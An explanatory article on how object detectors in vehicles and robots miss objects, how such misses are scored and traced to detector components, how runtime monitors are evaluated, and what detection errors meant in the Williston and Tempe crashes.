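# Monitoring object detectors for missed objects: how misses differ from spurious detections, and how they can be caught at runtime

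## What counts as a missed object, a spurious detection and a badly placed box?

An object detector is a program, usually a neural network, that finds objects of chosen kinds in sensor data and draws a box around each one. Self-driving cars, mobile robots and drones depend on detectors because their path-planning software works from these boxes. A detector can miss an object that is there, report one that is not, or put the box for a real object in the wrong place. Nobody knows how to rule these mistakes out in advance, so engineers add runtime monitors, which are separate mechanisms that judge during operation whether the machine can rely on the detector's output. Missed objects are harder for a monitor to catch than spurious or badly placed boxes, because a miss may leave nothing in the output to inspect.

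### What a detector takes in and puts out

The input is a camera image or a LiDAR point cloud, the set of 3D points that a scanning laser measures. The developers choose the target classes beforehand. In an example from *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022), the classes are "person" and "dog", so trees, fences and frisbees are background and the detector should not detect them.

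For each object it finds, the detector outputs a box, a class label and a confidence score. In an image the box is a rectangle; in a point cloud it is a block with a length, width, height and heading. The detector computes many more candidate boxes than it reports, and it discards those that score below a confidence threshold. Developers choose that threshold, and their choices vary widely. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.695 for a detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), a study of a monitor for LiDAR detectors, counts every box that scores above 0.1. An object whose only box scores 0.4 is a miss at the first threshold but may be a hit at the second.

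### How testers score the output

Testers score a detector against ground truth, a human-checked list of the objects present, each with its own box. They pair reported boxes with true ones and usually measure the fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolbox for diagnosing detector errors, set out the standard matching rule. A reported box matches a true object if the two have the same class and their IoU exceeds a limit, normally 0.5. Each object can match at most one box. If several boxes qualify, the one with the highest overlap wins (in some versions of the rule, the one with the highest confidence) and the rest count as errors. The result is three counts:

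- true positives (TP), the boxes that match an object;
- false positives (FP), or spurious detections, the boxes that match none;
- false negatives (FN), or misses, the objects that no box matches.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN). If a street scene contains ten cars and the detector reports nine boxes, eight of which match a car, its precision is 8/9 and its recall 8/10.

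Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold, so benchmarks usually combine them into one number. Testers sort all the boxes from a whole dataset by confidence, compute precision and recall at each point down the list, and plot one against the other. The area under that curve is the average precision for a class, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP). mAP is useful for ranking detectors but is a poor guide to whether a detector overlooked somebody in a particular frame. Keser and Knoll (2026) point out in *LFA*, a study of a monitor for camera detectors, that averaging by class can mask individual missed objects.

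### One box, two errors

For example, a detector might predict a box of the right class and size for a pedestrian but place it 30 pixels too far to the right. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the two boxes share a strip 70 pixels wide, with an area of 14,000 pixels, and together they cover 26,000. IoU is 0.54, and the detection counts as correct. If the predicted box were another 10 pixels to the right, the shared area would fall to 12,000, the total would rise to 28,000, and IoU would be 0.43. The two boxes would no longer match, so the predicted box would count as a spurious detection and the pedestrian as a miss.

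The switch comes at a shift of about 33 pixels, a third of the box's width, though nothing in the street changes at that point. Where it comes depends partly on the box's shape. A box 40 pixels too low, instead of 40 pixels to the side, would have an IoU of 0.67 and pass. It also depends on the IoU limit the testers choose. Dario and colleagues use 0.7 because a landing aircraft needs an accurate position, and under that limit a sideways shift of 18 pixels fails.

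If the box around the pedestrian is 40 pixels off, the result is scored as no true positives, one spurious detection and one miss. A detector that overlooked the pedestrian completely and drew a box on a bare wall would get the same score. The two cases differ for the vehicle, because with the misplaced box the planner still has a pedestrian to avoid, only slightly out of place. Poor localisation is therefore a third kind of error, which ordinary scoring counts as a spurious detection plus a miss.

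Scoring also hides poor localisation in boxes that pass the IoU limit, since a box with an IoU of 0.54 earns as much credit as a perfect fit. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, object to this and argue that a complete measure has to capture false positives, false negatives and localisation error. They construct three detectors that have the same average precision but quite different faults. Their own measure adds up the spurious detections, the misses and a placement penalty between 0 and 1 for each matched box, then divides the sum by the total number of spurious detections, misses and matched boxes. Unlike average precision, it can be split back into its parts.

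### The six error types of TIDE

Bolya and colleagues separate the errors more finely. They keep the usual limit of 0.5 for a match and add a second limit of 0.1, below which they treat a box as lying on background.

| TIDE error type | What happened | Can it go with a miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The box fits an object (IoU of at least 0.5) but has the wrong class | Yes |
| Localisation | The class is right but IoU is only 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes |
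| Classification and localisation | The class is wrong and IoU is 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Duplicate | The box fits an object that a higher-scoring box has already matched | No |
| Background | The box has an IoU of 0.1 or less with every object | No |
| Missed ground truth | An undetected object that the errors above do not account for | Always |

The pedestrian box that was 40 pixels off is a localisation error in this scheme. If it were more than about 82 pixels off, it would be a background error and the pedestrian would count as missed ground truth. The last column uses "can" because a badly placed box causes a miss only if no better box covers the same object. The third row is slightly contested. Miller and colleagues list it among the errors that may cause a miss. Bolya and colleagues list only classification, localisation and missed ground truth, because when both class and place are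 wrong, one cannot be sure which object the box was for.

"Missed ground truth" is thus narrower than "miss" in the ordinary count. Some misses leave a box with the wrong label or in the wrong place, while others leave no trace in the output.

How many misses belong to each group depends heavily on the IoU limit, so a count of misses means little without the matching rule behind it. Bolya and colleagues took one fixed set of boxes, which the detector Mask R-CNN had produced on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and scored it under increasingly strict limits. They weighed each error type by how many points correcting it alone would add to average precision. As the limit rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the weight of localisation error rose from 6.2 points to 55.1. Missed ground truth stayed near 7 points up to a limit of 0.8 and ended at 4.9. The weight of false negatives as a whole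 more than doubled for the same boxes, from 15.3 to 33.2.

Ground truth can also be wrong. Bolya and colleagues traced 30 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident localisation errors to bad annotation, and 50 of its 100 most confident background errors. Some annotators had drawn a box too large or left an object out. Other cases depended on judgement, such as whether a mannequin counts as a person.

### Matching by distance in 3D

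Some benchmarks for 3D detection match boxes by IoU, and others use distance. KITTI, an early driving dataset, uses IoU with boxes that may be rotated, and *CenterNet3D* (2020) gives the minimum IoU as 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. In *nuScenes*, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) match by the distance between box centres on the ground plane. They compute average precision at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and take the mean. They chose distance because pedestrians and bicycles have small footprints. A footprint half a metre across, shifted by half a metre, no longer overlaps the original, so its IoU is 0 even though the detection is close. Distance matching also separates finding an object from measuring its extent, and *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that sparse LiDAR points are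 often not enough to measure extent. For slow robots in crowds, *RoboSense* (2024) offers a different distance measure, taken to the point of an obstacle that the robot would hit first.

Matching by centre distance has a different weakness, because it accepts a box with the right centre but the wrong length or heading. A large radius also accepts boxes whose centres are well off. Yatbaz and colleagues count an object as found if a box of the right class lies within 3 metres of it, and they state that their label cannot distinguish a complete omission from a badly placed box. Keser and Knoll label camera frames using an IoU limit of 0.5, so a pedestrian box 40 pixels off would make the whole frame count as an error. Both teams say they monitor for missed objects, but they count somewhat different events.

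### Errors of the detector and errors of the monitor

This scoring requires ground truth, which is available for test data but not at runtime. A monitor in a moving vehicle has to infer errors from other data, such as activations, the numbers computed by the detector's inner layers. Researchers need ground truth to build and test the monitor. They run the detector on labelled data, mark each frame as faulty or sound, and check how well the monitor reproduces those marks without access to the labels. One missed object is enough to make a frame faulty, and an alarm about a frame does not locate the object.

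The monitor can also make errors, which are distinct from the detector's misses and spurious detections. It can fail to flag a detector error, or it can raise a false alarm when the detector made no error of the monitored kind. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) say in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that unflagged errors leave "residual hazard" in the system, and that false alarms carry an "availability cost" because the machine interrupts its job unnecessarily.

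The runway study gives real numbers for both levels. On 2,212 synthetic test images with one runway each, the detector had a precision of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781, and about a fifth of the images contained an error. Dario and colleagues then ran three monitors in series. Per 1,000 images, their results come to this:

| | Monitors reject the image | Monitors accept the image |
|---|---|---|
| Detector made an error | 97 | 105 |
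| Detector was right | 311 | 487 |

Monitor recall is the share of faulty cases that the monitor flags, here 97 of 202, or 48%. It is separate from the detector's own recall, which is 0.781. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 311 of 798, or 39%. Dario and colleagues report an availability cost of 31% because they divide false alarms by all images. An image counted as faulty if it contained either a miss or a spurious detection, so the 48% is not a recall for misses alone.

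Many papers use "false negative" for both the detector's misses and the monitor's, which can be confusing. The "false negative rate" that Keser and Knoll report is the share of faulty frames that their monitor failed to flag, and each of those frames is faulty because the detector missed an object. They also show two false alarms on KITTI that they attribute to missing labels. But the detector had found the unlabelled objects in both images, so complete labels alone would not have made those alarms correct.

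### AUROC and the choice of an alarm threshold

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. To compare monitors without settling on a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots monitor recall against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, interpret AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a faulty one) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case (a sound one). Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

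High recall alone does not show that a monitor can tell faulty frames from sound ones. One simple baseline in the study by Yatbaz and colleagues raised an alarm when the detector's highest confidence score in a frame was low. It flagged 98% of the faulty frames but also 99% of the sound ones. Its AUROC was 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top score.

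A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work well in a vehicle either, because AUROC covers all thresholds and a vehicle uses only one. With the detector DETR on KITTI, Keser and Knoll's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for an older monitor. But at the thresholds used, it failed to flag 21% of the faulty frames, while the older one failed to flag 6%. Some studies therefore also report the false-alarm rate at 95% recall, which is the share of fault-free frames a monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the faulty ones. Random guessing would give a rate of 95%.

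Hendrycks and Gimpel also warn that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other. In Yatbaz and colleagues' test set, 918 of 6,019 frames were faulty, so a false-alarm rate of 18% on the remaining frames would produce as many false alarms as there are faulty frames.

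## How does a detector come to miss an object?

Scoring shows that a detector missed an object, but not why. The detector may have produced a good box that a later step discarded, or it may never have produced one. Miller and colleagues examined two widely used detectors to see which component had failed. They found five points at which an object can get lost, which they call "false negative mechanisms".

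### The path through an anchor-box detector

The five mechanisms apply to anchor-box detectors. These start from a dense grid of preset boxes of many sizes and shapes, called anchors, that covers the image. An object passes through four steps.

First, a network called the backbone turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers describing what the image looks like around each point. Miller and colleagues assign no mechanism for missing objects to the backbone because it does not locate or classify them, although weak features can hamper every later step.

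The second step picks out regions that may contain an object. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, a small region proposal network gives each anchor an "objectness" score, adjusts its edges and passes on those with the highest scores, which come to 1,000 proposals for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. A one-stage detector such as RetinaNet skips this selection and treats all its anchors as proposals, 163,206 for the same image. In a *proposal process* failure, no proposal fits the object, so the later steps never receive the right part of the image.

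The third step refines the proposals with two components. A regressor shifts the edges of each box to fit the object more tightly, and a classifier gives the box a score for each target class and one for background. In a *regressor* failure, a proposal fitted the object but the regressor moved it off. The classifier can fail in two ways. In *interclass classification*, it scores a well-placed box highly for the wrong target class, for example "dog" for a person. In *background classification*, none of the well-placed boxes reaches the confidence threshold for any target class.

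The fourth step removes duplicates, because many boxes usually land on the same object. The standard method, non-maximum suppression, ranks the boxes of a class by confidence and works down the list, deleting any box that overlaps a higher-ranked one by more than a set IoU, typically 0.5. If a worse-placed box outranks the best-placed one, the method deletes the best-placed box and the object is lost. Miller and colleagues call this failure *classifier calibration*.

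Suppose the detector produces two boxes for the pedestrian from the previous section, whose true box is 100 pixels wide. The first is 15 pixels too far right and has a score of 0.6, and the second is 40 pixels too far right and has a score of 0.8. Only the first would count as a hit, because its IoU with the true box is 0.74, while the second's is 0.43. The two boxes overlap each other with an IoU of 0.6, so non-maximum suppression keeps the second, which has the higher score, and deletes the first. The pedestrian is then missed, even though the detector had located and classified her correctly.

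### How the algorithm assigns a miss to a mechanism

For each missed object, the algorithm takes the true box and class, all the proposals, all the refined boxes and all their scores. Miller and colleagues set the IoU limit at 0.5 and the confidence threshold at 0.3. The algorithm then asks up to four questions in order:

1. Does any refined box have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object? If none does, go to question 4.
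2. Does any of these well-placed boxes score at least 0.3 for the correct class? If so, a correct detection existed and the removal of duplicates deleted it: classifier calibration.
3. Does any of them score at least 0.3 for another target class? If so, the mechanism is interclass classification. If not, it is background classification.
4. Did any proposal have an IoU of at least 0.5 before refinement? If so, the regressor spoiled it. If not, the proposal process failed.

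The algorithm classifies a miss by the box that came closest to detecting the object. If one well-placed box scores 0.35 for "dog" and fifty others score close to zero, the miss counts as interclass classification. "Background classification" is broader than its name suggests, since it includes a box that scores 0.29 for "person". The algorithm needs the true box, so it cannot be used as a monitor.

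### What happened on four datasets

Miller and colleagues tested both detectors on two collections of internet photographs and two sets of robot images. Of the internet collections, COCO has 80 target classes and ExDark contains low-light scenes. For iCubWorld, a person turned a book, bottle or cup in front of a humanoid robot, so the images show it from many odd angles. The last set comes from robots that the Australian research agency CSIRO entered in a DARPA competition, where they searched underground spaces for objects such as survivors, backpacks and fire extinguishers.

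| Dataset | Labelled objects | Missed by Faster R-CNN | Missed by RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,335 | 28.8% | 32.7% |
| ExDark | 23,710 | 28.4% | 30.3% |
| iCubWorld | 2,400 | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| CSIRO underground | 5,428 | 17.2% | 16.5% |

For the underground set, the researchers trained the detectors on about 28,000 images that the CSIRO team had collected itself, while the detectors in the other three rows were trained on COCO. The low rates underground therefore do not show that tunnels are easy for detectors.

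On the two internet collections, the misses divide as follows:

| Mechanism | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Regressor | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Background classification | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Interclass classification | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Classifier calibration | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

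The last three rows all concern the classifier. On COCO, they account for 77.5% of misses for Faster R-CNN and 94% for RetinaNet, while the regressor causes almost none. The share is lower for Faster R-CNN because it discards most of the image before classification and loses some objects at that stage. RetinaNet keeps every anchor, so its classifier has to separate a few objects from a very large number of background boxes.

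A larger backbone hardly changes this pattern. The largest one tested lowered Faster R-CNN's miss rate on COCO from 30.0% to 27.6% (the paper gives 28.8% for the smaller network elsewhere), but the share of misses due to background classification stayed between 58% and 59%.

The robot datasets differed from COCO, and from each other, in the share of misses each mechanism caused. On iCubWorld, interclass classification caused more than half of all misses. Its share was 44 percentage points higher than on COCO for Faster R-CNN and 55 points higher for RetinaNet. Miller and colleagues infer that the training photographs contained too few examples of the viewpoints in iCubWorld. On the underground images, background classification caused 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. Fixing every other mechanism would therefore remove only 5.4% of RetinaNet's misses underground, compared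 with 22.1% on COCO.

Part of this contrast may arise because the underground detectors had different training data and only nine kinds of object to confuse with one another. Even so, a developer cannot tell from a benchmark why a detector will fail on a particular robot.

### Why "localisation" errors usually come from the classifier

Miller and colleagues also sorted the COCO misses by the TIDE error types, which describe only what the output looks like. About half were of the "missed ground truth" type (47.2% for Faster R-CNN and 51.9% for RetinaNet). Another 41.6% and 39.5%, respectively, involved a badly placed box, with the right class or the wrong one. Most of these came from the classifier rather than the regressor, which adjusts the boxes and caused at most 2.5% of all misses.

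The pedestrian with two boxes shows one way this happens. The output contains only the badly placed box because it scored higher than the well-placed one. But classifier calibration accounts for only about 7% of misses on COCO, far too few to explain 40%. For RetinaNet, the proposal process and the regressor together add another 6%. So in most of its "localisation" misses, the classifier must have given a well-placed box too low a score or the wrong class, while a worse-placed box on the same object cleared the threshold. Improving the regressor would not address the cause of these misses.

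### The same question for a drone detector

A more recent count comes from a very different machine. Sadoun, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *SparseVoxelDet*, present a detector that finds drones with an event camera, a sensor whose pixels report changes in brightness instead of taking complete pictures. They ran it on 103,672 frames with 121,982 labelled drones. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector found 87.5% of the drones and missed 15,215. The researchers assigned each miss to a single cause:

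| Cause | Misses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A box fitted the drone but scored below the threshold | 10,285 | 67.6% |
| A box scored high enough but had an IoU below 0.5 | 3,304 | 21.7% |
| Non-maximum suppression removed the box | 1,319 | 8.7% |
| No candidate box overlapped the drone at all | 302 | 2.0% |
| Another box outranked a sufficient one | 5 | under 0.1% |

The largest group corresponds roughly to background classification, and its share lies between the two COCO figures for that mechanism. The 2.0% is not comparable with the 20.0% and 5.9% that the proposal process caused on COCO. Miller and colleagues attribute a miss to the proposal process unless a proposal has an IoU of at least 0.5, whereas the 2.0% includes only drones with no overlap at all.

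Sadoun and colleagues then checked the camera data inside the 302 boxes without a candidate and found no active pixels in any of them. In an equally large sample of detected drones, the lowest count was 14 active pixels and the median was 232. The researchers conclude that the detector had no evidence to use in these cases. This result does not depend on the choice of threshold.

Nearly all of this detector's misses had a candidate box somewhere, but a pedestrian detector might not divide its misses in the same proportions. The drone detector had only one class, so none of its misses could be interclass classification errors. The researchers also used the same frames to choose the final version of the network, and the share of drones found ranged from 52% to 99% between recordings. A different confidence threshold would shift misses into or out of the largest group (a later section discusses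 lowering it).

### Transformer detectors

Miller and colleagues leave transformer detectors to future work. DETR, the best-known of these, has no anchors. It starts from several hundred "object queries" and turns each into a box with a set of class probabilities, including one for "no object". During training, a matching procedure pairs every true object with exactly one prediction, and the remaining predictions are penalised unless they predict "no object".

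*Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) shows that this training gives one prediction per object a realistic confidence and pushes the rest to near zero, even when their boxes fit the object well. On images where DETR's predictions are uncertain, the confidence of the main prediction does not rise, while that of the others stays level or rises slightly. An object that DETR scores too low may therefore have several well-placed boxes, all with low confidence. Easily detected objects also have such low-confidence boxes, so one alone does not indicate a miss. A cluster of them with no confident box among them would be a better sign.

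Other evidence suggests that some objects disappear earlier. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained networks to rebuild the input image from DETR's activations at successive stages. In their examples, a bicycle and some potted plants that DETR failed to detect were clearly visible in the photograph, faded in the images rebuilt from the backbone and the encoder, and disappeared from those rebuilt from the decoder, the stage that produces the predictions. In spurious detections, by contrast, features of the wrong class often grew clearer in the later stages. A check of 200 randomly chosen errors supported both trends.

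This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A rebuilt image shows only what the rebuilding network could recover, and the decoder's activations may hold faint information about the bicycle that the network missed. The two studies are compatible if some missed objects reach the decoder with a low score and others fade before reaching it. Neither study measures how many misses are of each kind.

### LiDAR detectors

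*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2023) introduces TIDE3D, the nearest equivalent to TIDE for 3D detectors. TIDE3D splits localisation error into errors of position, size and orientation. Like TIDE, it examines the detector's output and does not identify the component that failed.

*Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) reports how often a detector produces no candidate box for an object. The paper describes a system that labels recorded LiDAR data and can therefore use later frames as well as earlier ones. In a test on about a million vehicle boxes and 450,000 pedestrian boxes, the underlying detector produced no overlapping box for 2.05% of all the vehicles and 2.21% of all the pedestrians, even with up to 200 predictions allowed per frame. When the system followed each object forwards and backwards in time, these shares fell to 0.48% and 0.53%.

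The laser returned few points from most of the remaining objects. Half had fewer than 5 points and 90% had fewer than 24. Many were also in view for less than 2.5 seconds, which left little time to detect them in another frame.

### Causes outside the network

Detectors often miss objects because of the scene or the sensor. *TJU-DHD* (2020), which presents a dataset of traffic and campus scenes, reports that the objects the detector Cascade R-CNN usually misses are occluded, small or poorly lit. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compares three camera detectors with three LiDAR detectors on pedestrians. All six did better on pedestrians who were less occluded. Distance mattered more for the cameras, so a pedestrian who is hard to detect with one sensor may be easy to detect with the other.

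A LiDAR can also receive nothing from an object. In nuScenes, 15.6% of the labelled objects contain no laser points, according to *Far3Det* (2022). Some were hidden in that frame, and annotators labelled them from the frames before or after. Others were too far away to return the beam. About a third were not occluded, so a camera might well have seen them. The standard nuScenes evaluation leaves out all objects without laser points, so a detector can miss every one of them without affecting its score.

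Rain can have the same effect at close range. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows two cars side by side on a rainy day. The black car has almost no laser points because too little light came back from it, while the white car has a normal number.

The background also affects whether a detector misses an object. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that misses were concentrated where drones flew in front of vegetation or buildings, and were rarer against open sky and water. The drones that all the tested detectors missed were mostly along a building façade, so switching from one of these detectors to another would not have helped there.

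A detector can also miss an object because its training data contained few examples of that class. *FOMO-3D* (2026), a study of such classes, shows scenes in which a LiDAR detector misses a traffic cone, a construction vehicle and a construction worker. A detector that also used large pretrained image models found all three. These scenes are selected examples, so they don't show how often such misses occur.

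A detector has no output for a class that is absent from its training data. If a sofa falls off a lorry, a detector trained on cars, cyclists and pedestrians can only treat it as background or mistake it for one of those three. Under the usual scoring, the detector is right to ignore the sofa, so no miss rate in this section includes such objects. The rates also leave out objects that annotators overlooked. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports such omissions in COCO, KITTI and two other datasets.

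### Misses with and without an internal trace

For a monitor, the important difference between misses is whether the object left any trace inside the detector. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) describes a method that estimates the probability that each reported box is wrong. The method does not cover misses, because a missed object has no reported box whose activations it could examine.

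Detectors usually produce a candidate box for a missed object one step before the final output. Misses caused by classifier calibration, interclass classification or background classification all involve a well-placed box that the detector later discarded or mislabelled, and they make up the large majority of both detectors' misses on COCO. For the drone detector, 98% of misses had a candidate box that at least overlapped the object.

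A trace of this kind is not yet a usable warning. Miller and colleagues suggest looking for regions with high objectness but no reported box, and they note that the region proposal network had proposed the object's region in every case of background classification. This is nearly true by definition, because a miss counts as background classification only if a proposal for the object survived the selection. Faster R-CNN passes on 1,000 proposals per image, while the average COCO image in their test contains about seven labelled objects. A monitor would have to pick out the proposal that covers a missed pedestrian from hundreds that cover walls, trees or people already found. A later section examines monitors that attempt this.

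Other misses leave no such trace, either because the network loses the object or because the sensor never records it. DETR's bicycle was visible in the image but faded within the network, so a monitor that reads the earlier layers, or a second network that works from the same image, might still find it. The drones without active pixels and the cars without laser points never entered the data, so no analysis of the detector's activations in that frame can recover them. For 136 of the 302 empty drone boxes, the event camera did register activity in a neighbouring frame, so a monitor that used more than one frame might have caught those drones. The other 166 boxes were empty in the neighbouring frames too, and finding those drones would have required frames from a longer period or a different sensor.

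## What does each error do to a vehicle or a robot?

A detector's output usually passes through several programs before it affects the brakes. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into tracks, one for each object, and estimates how fast each object is moving. A prediction module extends the tracks a few seconds into the future, and a planner chooses a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted positions. A detection error does harm only if it gets through these stages and changes what the vehicle does.

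Trackers compensate for many brief detection errors. If the detector loses a tracked pedestrian for one frame, the tracker can estimate where she is from her last known position and speed. Many trackers also wait for boxes in several frames before they confirm a track. This keeps a spurious box that appears only once from reaching the planner, but it also delays the reaction to real objects. Trackers cannot compensate when the detector has missed a pedestrian since she came into view. She has no track, so the planner treats the road where she stands as free.

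### How long the object goes undetected

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If it brakes at a steady 6 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/2a, or about 16 metres. The car keeps its speed while the detector misses the object, so each half second of missed detection adds about 7 metres to the distance the car travels before it stops.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane 30 metres ahead when she comes into view, and the car starts braking as soon as the detector finds her.

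| Time until the detector finds her | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car stops 14 m short of her |
| 0.5 s | The car stops 7 m short of her |
| 1.0 s | The car stops right in front of her |
| 1.5 s | The car hits her at 33 km/h |
| 2.0 s | The car hits her at 46 km/h |

At ten frames per second, ten misses in a row use up the whole margin. Ten misses scattered over a minute would probably do no harm, because the tracker could bridge each one. The count of misses is the same in both cases.

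Distance matters in the same way. If the pedestrian were 100 metres away, the detector could miss her for six seconds and the car would still stop in time. If she stepped out 10 metres ahead, the car would hit her even with a perfect detector. The car never has to brake for a pedestrian walking away along the pavement, so a miss of any length may have no effect.

### How far a badly placed box moves the object

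A single camera does not measure distance directly. One common way to estimate it assumes that the road is flat and that the object stands on it, so the lower edge of the box marks where the object touches the ground. If the camera looks straight ahead from a height h and has a focal length of f pixels, a point on the road at distance Z appears fh/Z pixels below the horizon. The software measures this offset, y, and calculates Z = fh/y.

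With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera height of 1.5 metres, the feet of a pedestrian 30 metres away appear 50 pixels below the horizon. If the lower edge of her bounding box is 5 pixels too high, the estimated distance is 33 metres and the car brakes later than it should. If the edge is 5 pixels too low, the estimate is 27 metres and the car brakes early. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance. The same 5 pixels change the estimate by only 0.3 metres for an object 10 metres away, but for an object 60 metres away they produce an estimate of either 50 or 75 metres.

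This error has little effect on ordinary scores. With this camera, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 57 pixels high at 30 metres. A box whose lower edge is 5 pixels off misplaces that pedestrian by about 3 metres, but it still has an IoU of about 0.91 and passes. The pedestrian box in the first section counted as a miss because it was 40 pixels too far to the right. That box is 200 pixels high, so the pedestrian is 8.5 metres away and the error is only 34 centimetres.

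A jittering box also causes errors in the speed estimate. If the lower edge jumps from 5 pixels too high to 5 pixels too low between two frames, the pedestrian appears to have moved 6 metres in a tenth of a second, or 60 metres per second. Trackers smooth out such jumps, but smoothing takes several frames, which delays the response to real changes.

### What a planner does with missing and invented cars

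Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, tested how missed and spurious detections affect planning. They deleted correctly detected cars from detector output for nuScenes scenes, or added cars that did not exist, and ran a planner on the result. One of their measures, Planning KL-divergence (PKL), compares where the planner would drive given the detector's boxes with where it would drive given the ground truth. A PKL of 0 means the two plans are the same.

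In one scene, the vehicle turns right at a junction while two cars cross in front of it. The researchers tried two LiDAR detectors, PPT and SSN:

| Detector output | PKL with PPT | PKL with SSN |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 3.67 |
| One invented car added in front | 20.74 | 5.17 |
| Nearest real car deleted | 4.50 | 3.31 |

PPT had already reported two spurious cars in front of the vehicle, and the researchers suspect that these and the third together forced a large detour. With SSN, deleting a real car brought the plan slightly closer to the correct one.

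Across 100 scenes, invented cars also changed the PKL more than deleted ones. PKL measures how much the plan changes, and swerving round an invented car can be a large change without causing a collision, so this result doesn't show that spurious detections are more dangerous. The invented cars were also more likely to be in the vehicle's path, because the researchers placed them within 5 metres to either side of the vehicle's centre and at most 30 metres ahead, while the deleted cars could be up to 40 metres away in any direction.

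### Williston: a truck that the car did not detect

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck turning left across its path, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports daylight, clear weather and a dry road. The car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h). The car's records contain no sign that the system identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The system gave no warning and did not brake, although the data indicate that collision warning and emergency braking were both switched on.

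This was a clear and prolonged miss. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (2017), estimates in its crash report that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. The car covered about 230 metres in that time, and would have needed 91 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². A system that detected the truck four seconds late could still have stopped the car in time.

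The Tesla braked automatically only when its camera and radar agreed on a target. NHTSA explains that the camera system classified targets using a large set of images of the backs of vehicles, so the side of a trailer was not a true target. The radar was meant for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. None of the manufacturers and suppliers NHTSA asked had designed the emergency braking in models up to 2016 for crossing traffic. After the crash, NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes with an artificial car crossing in front of them, and neither responded effectively.

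NHTSA found no defect and closed its inquiry in January 2017. The NTSB attributed the crash to both drivers, listing the truck driver's failure to give way first. It is debatable whether the trailer counts as a missed object under the scoring rules because, like the sofa in the previous section, the side of a trailer was not something the system had been built to find.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whom the car detected

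In 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with a bicycle at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, so she was not missing from its output. At the impact speed of 39 mph (63 km/h), a car travels nearly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and can stop in about 25 metres by braking at 6 m/s².

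The system first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Streetsblog USA's *Report Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the system could not predict her path correctly because its classification kept changing. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened, and even then it did not brake hard. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added to delay planned braking for one second so that false alarms would not cause extreme manoeuvres. The design also ruled out emergency braking when it could soften a crash but not prevent it. The system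 relied instead on the human operator, who was looking down until about a second before the impact.

By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 16 mph if it had started braking at 6 m/s² when 1.2 seconds remained, and at about 36 mph if it had started one second later.

Ordinary scoring would still count a miss in the frames where the system classified her as a vehicle. But a monitor that looks for overlooked objects would probably not have raised an alarm, because the system had already detected an object where she was.

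### Unwarranted braking, and gates and chains

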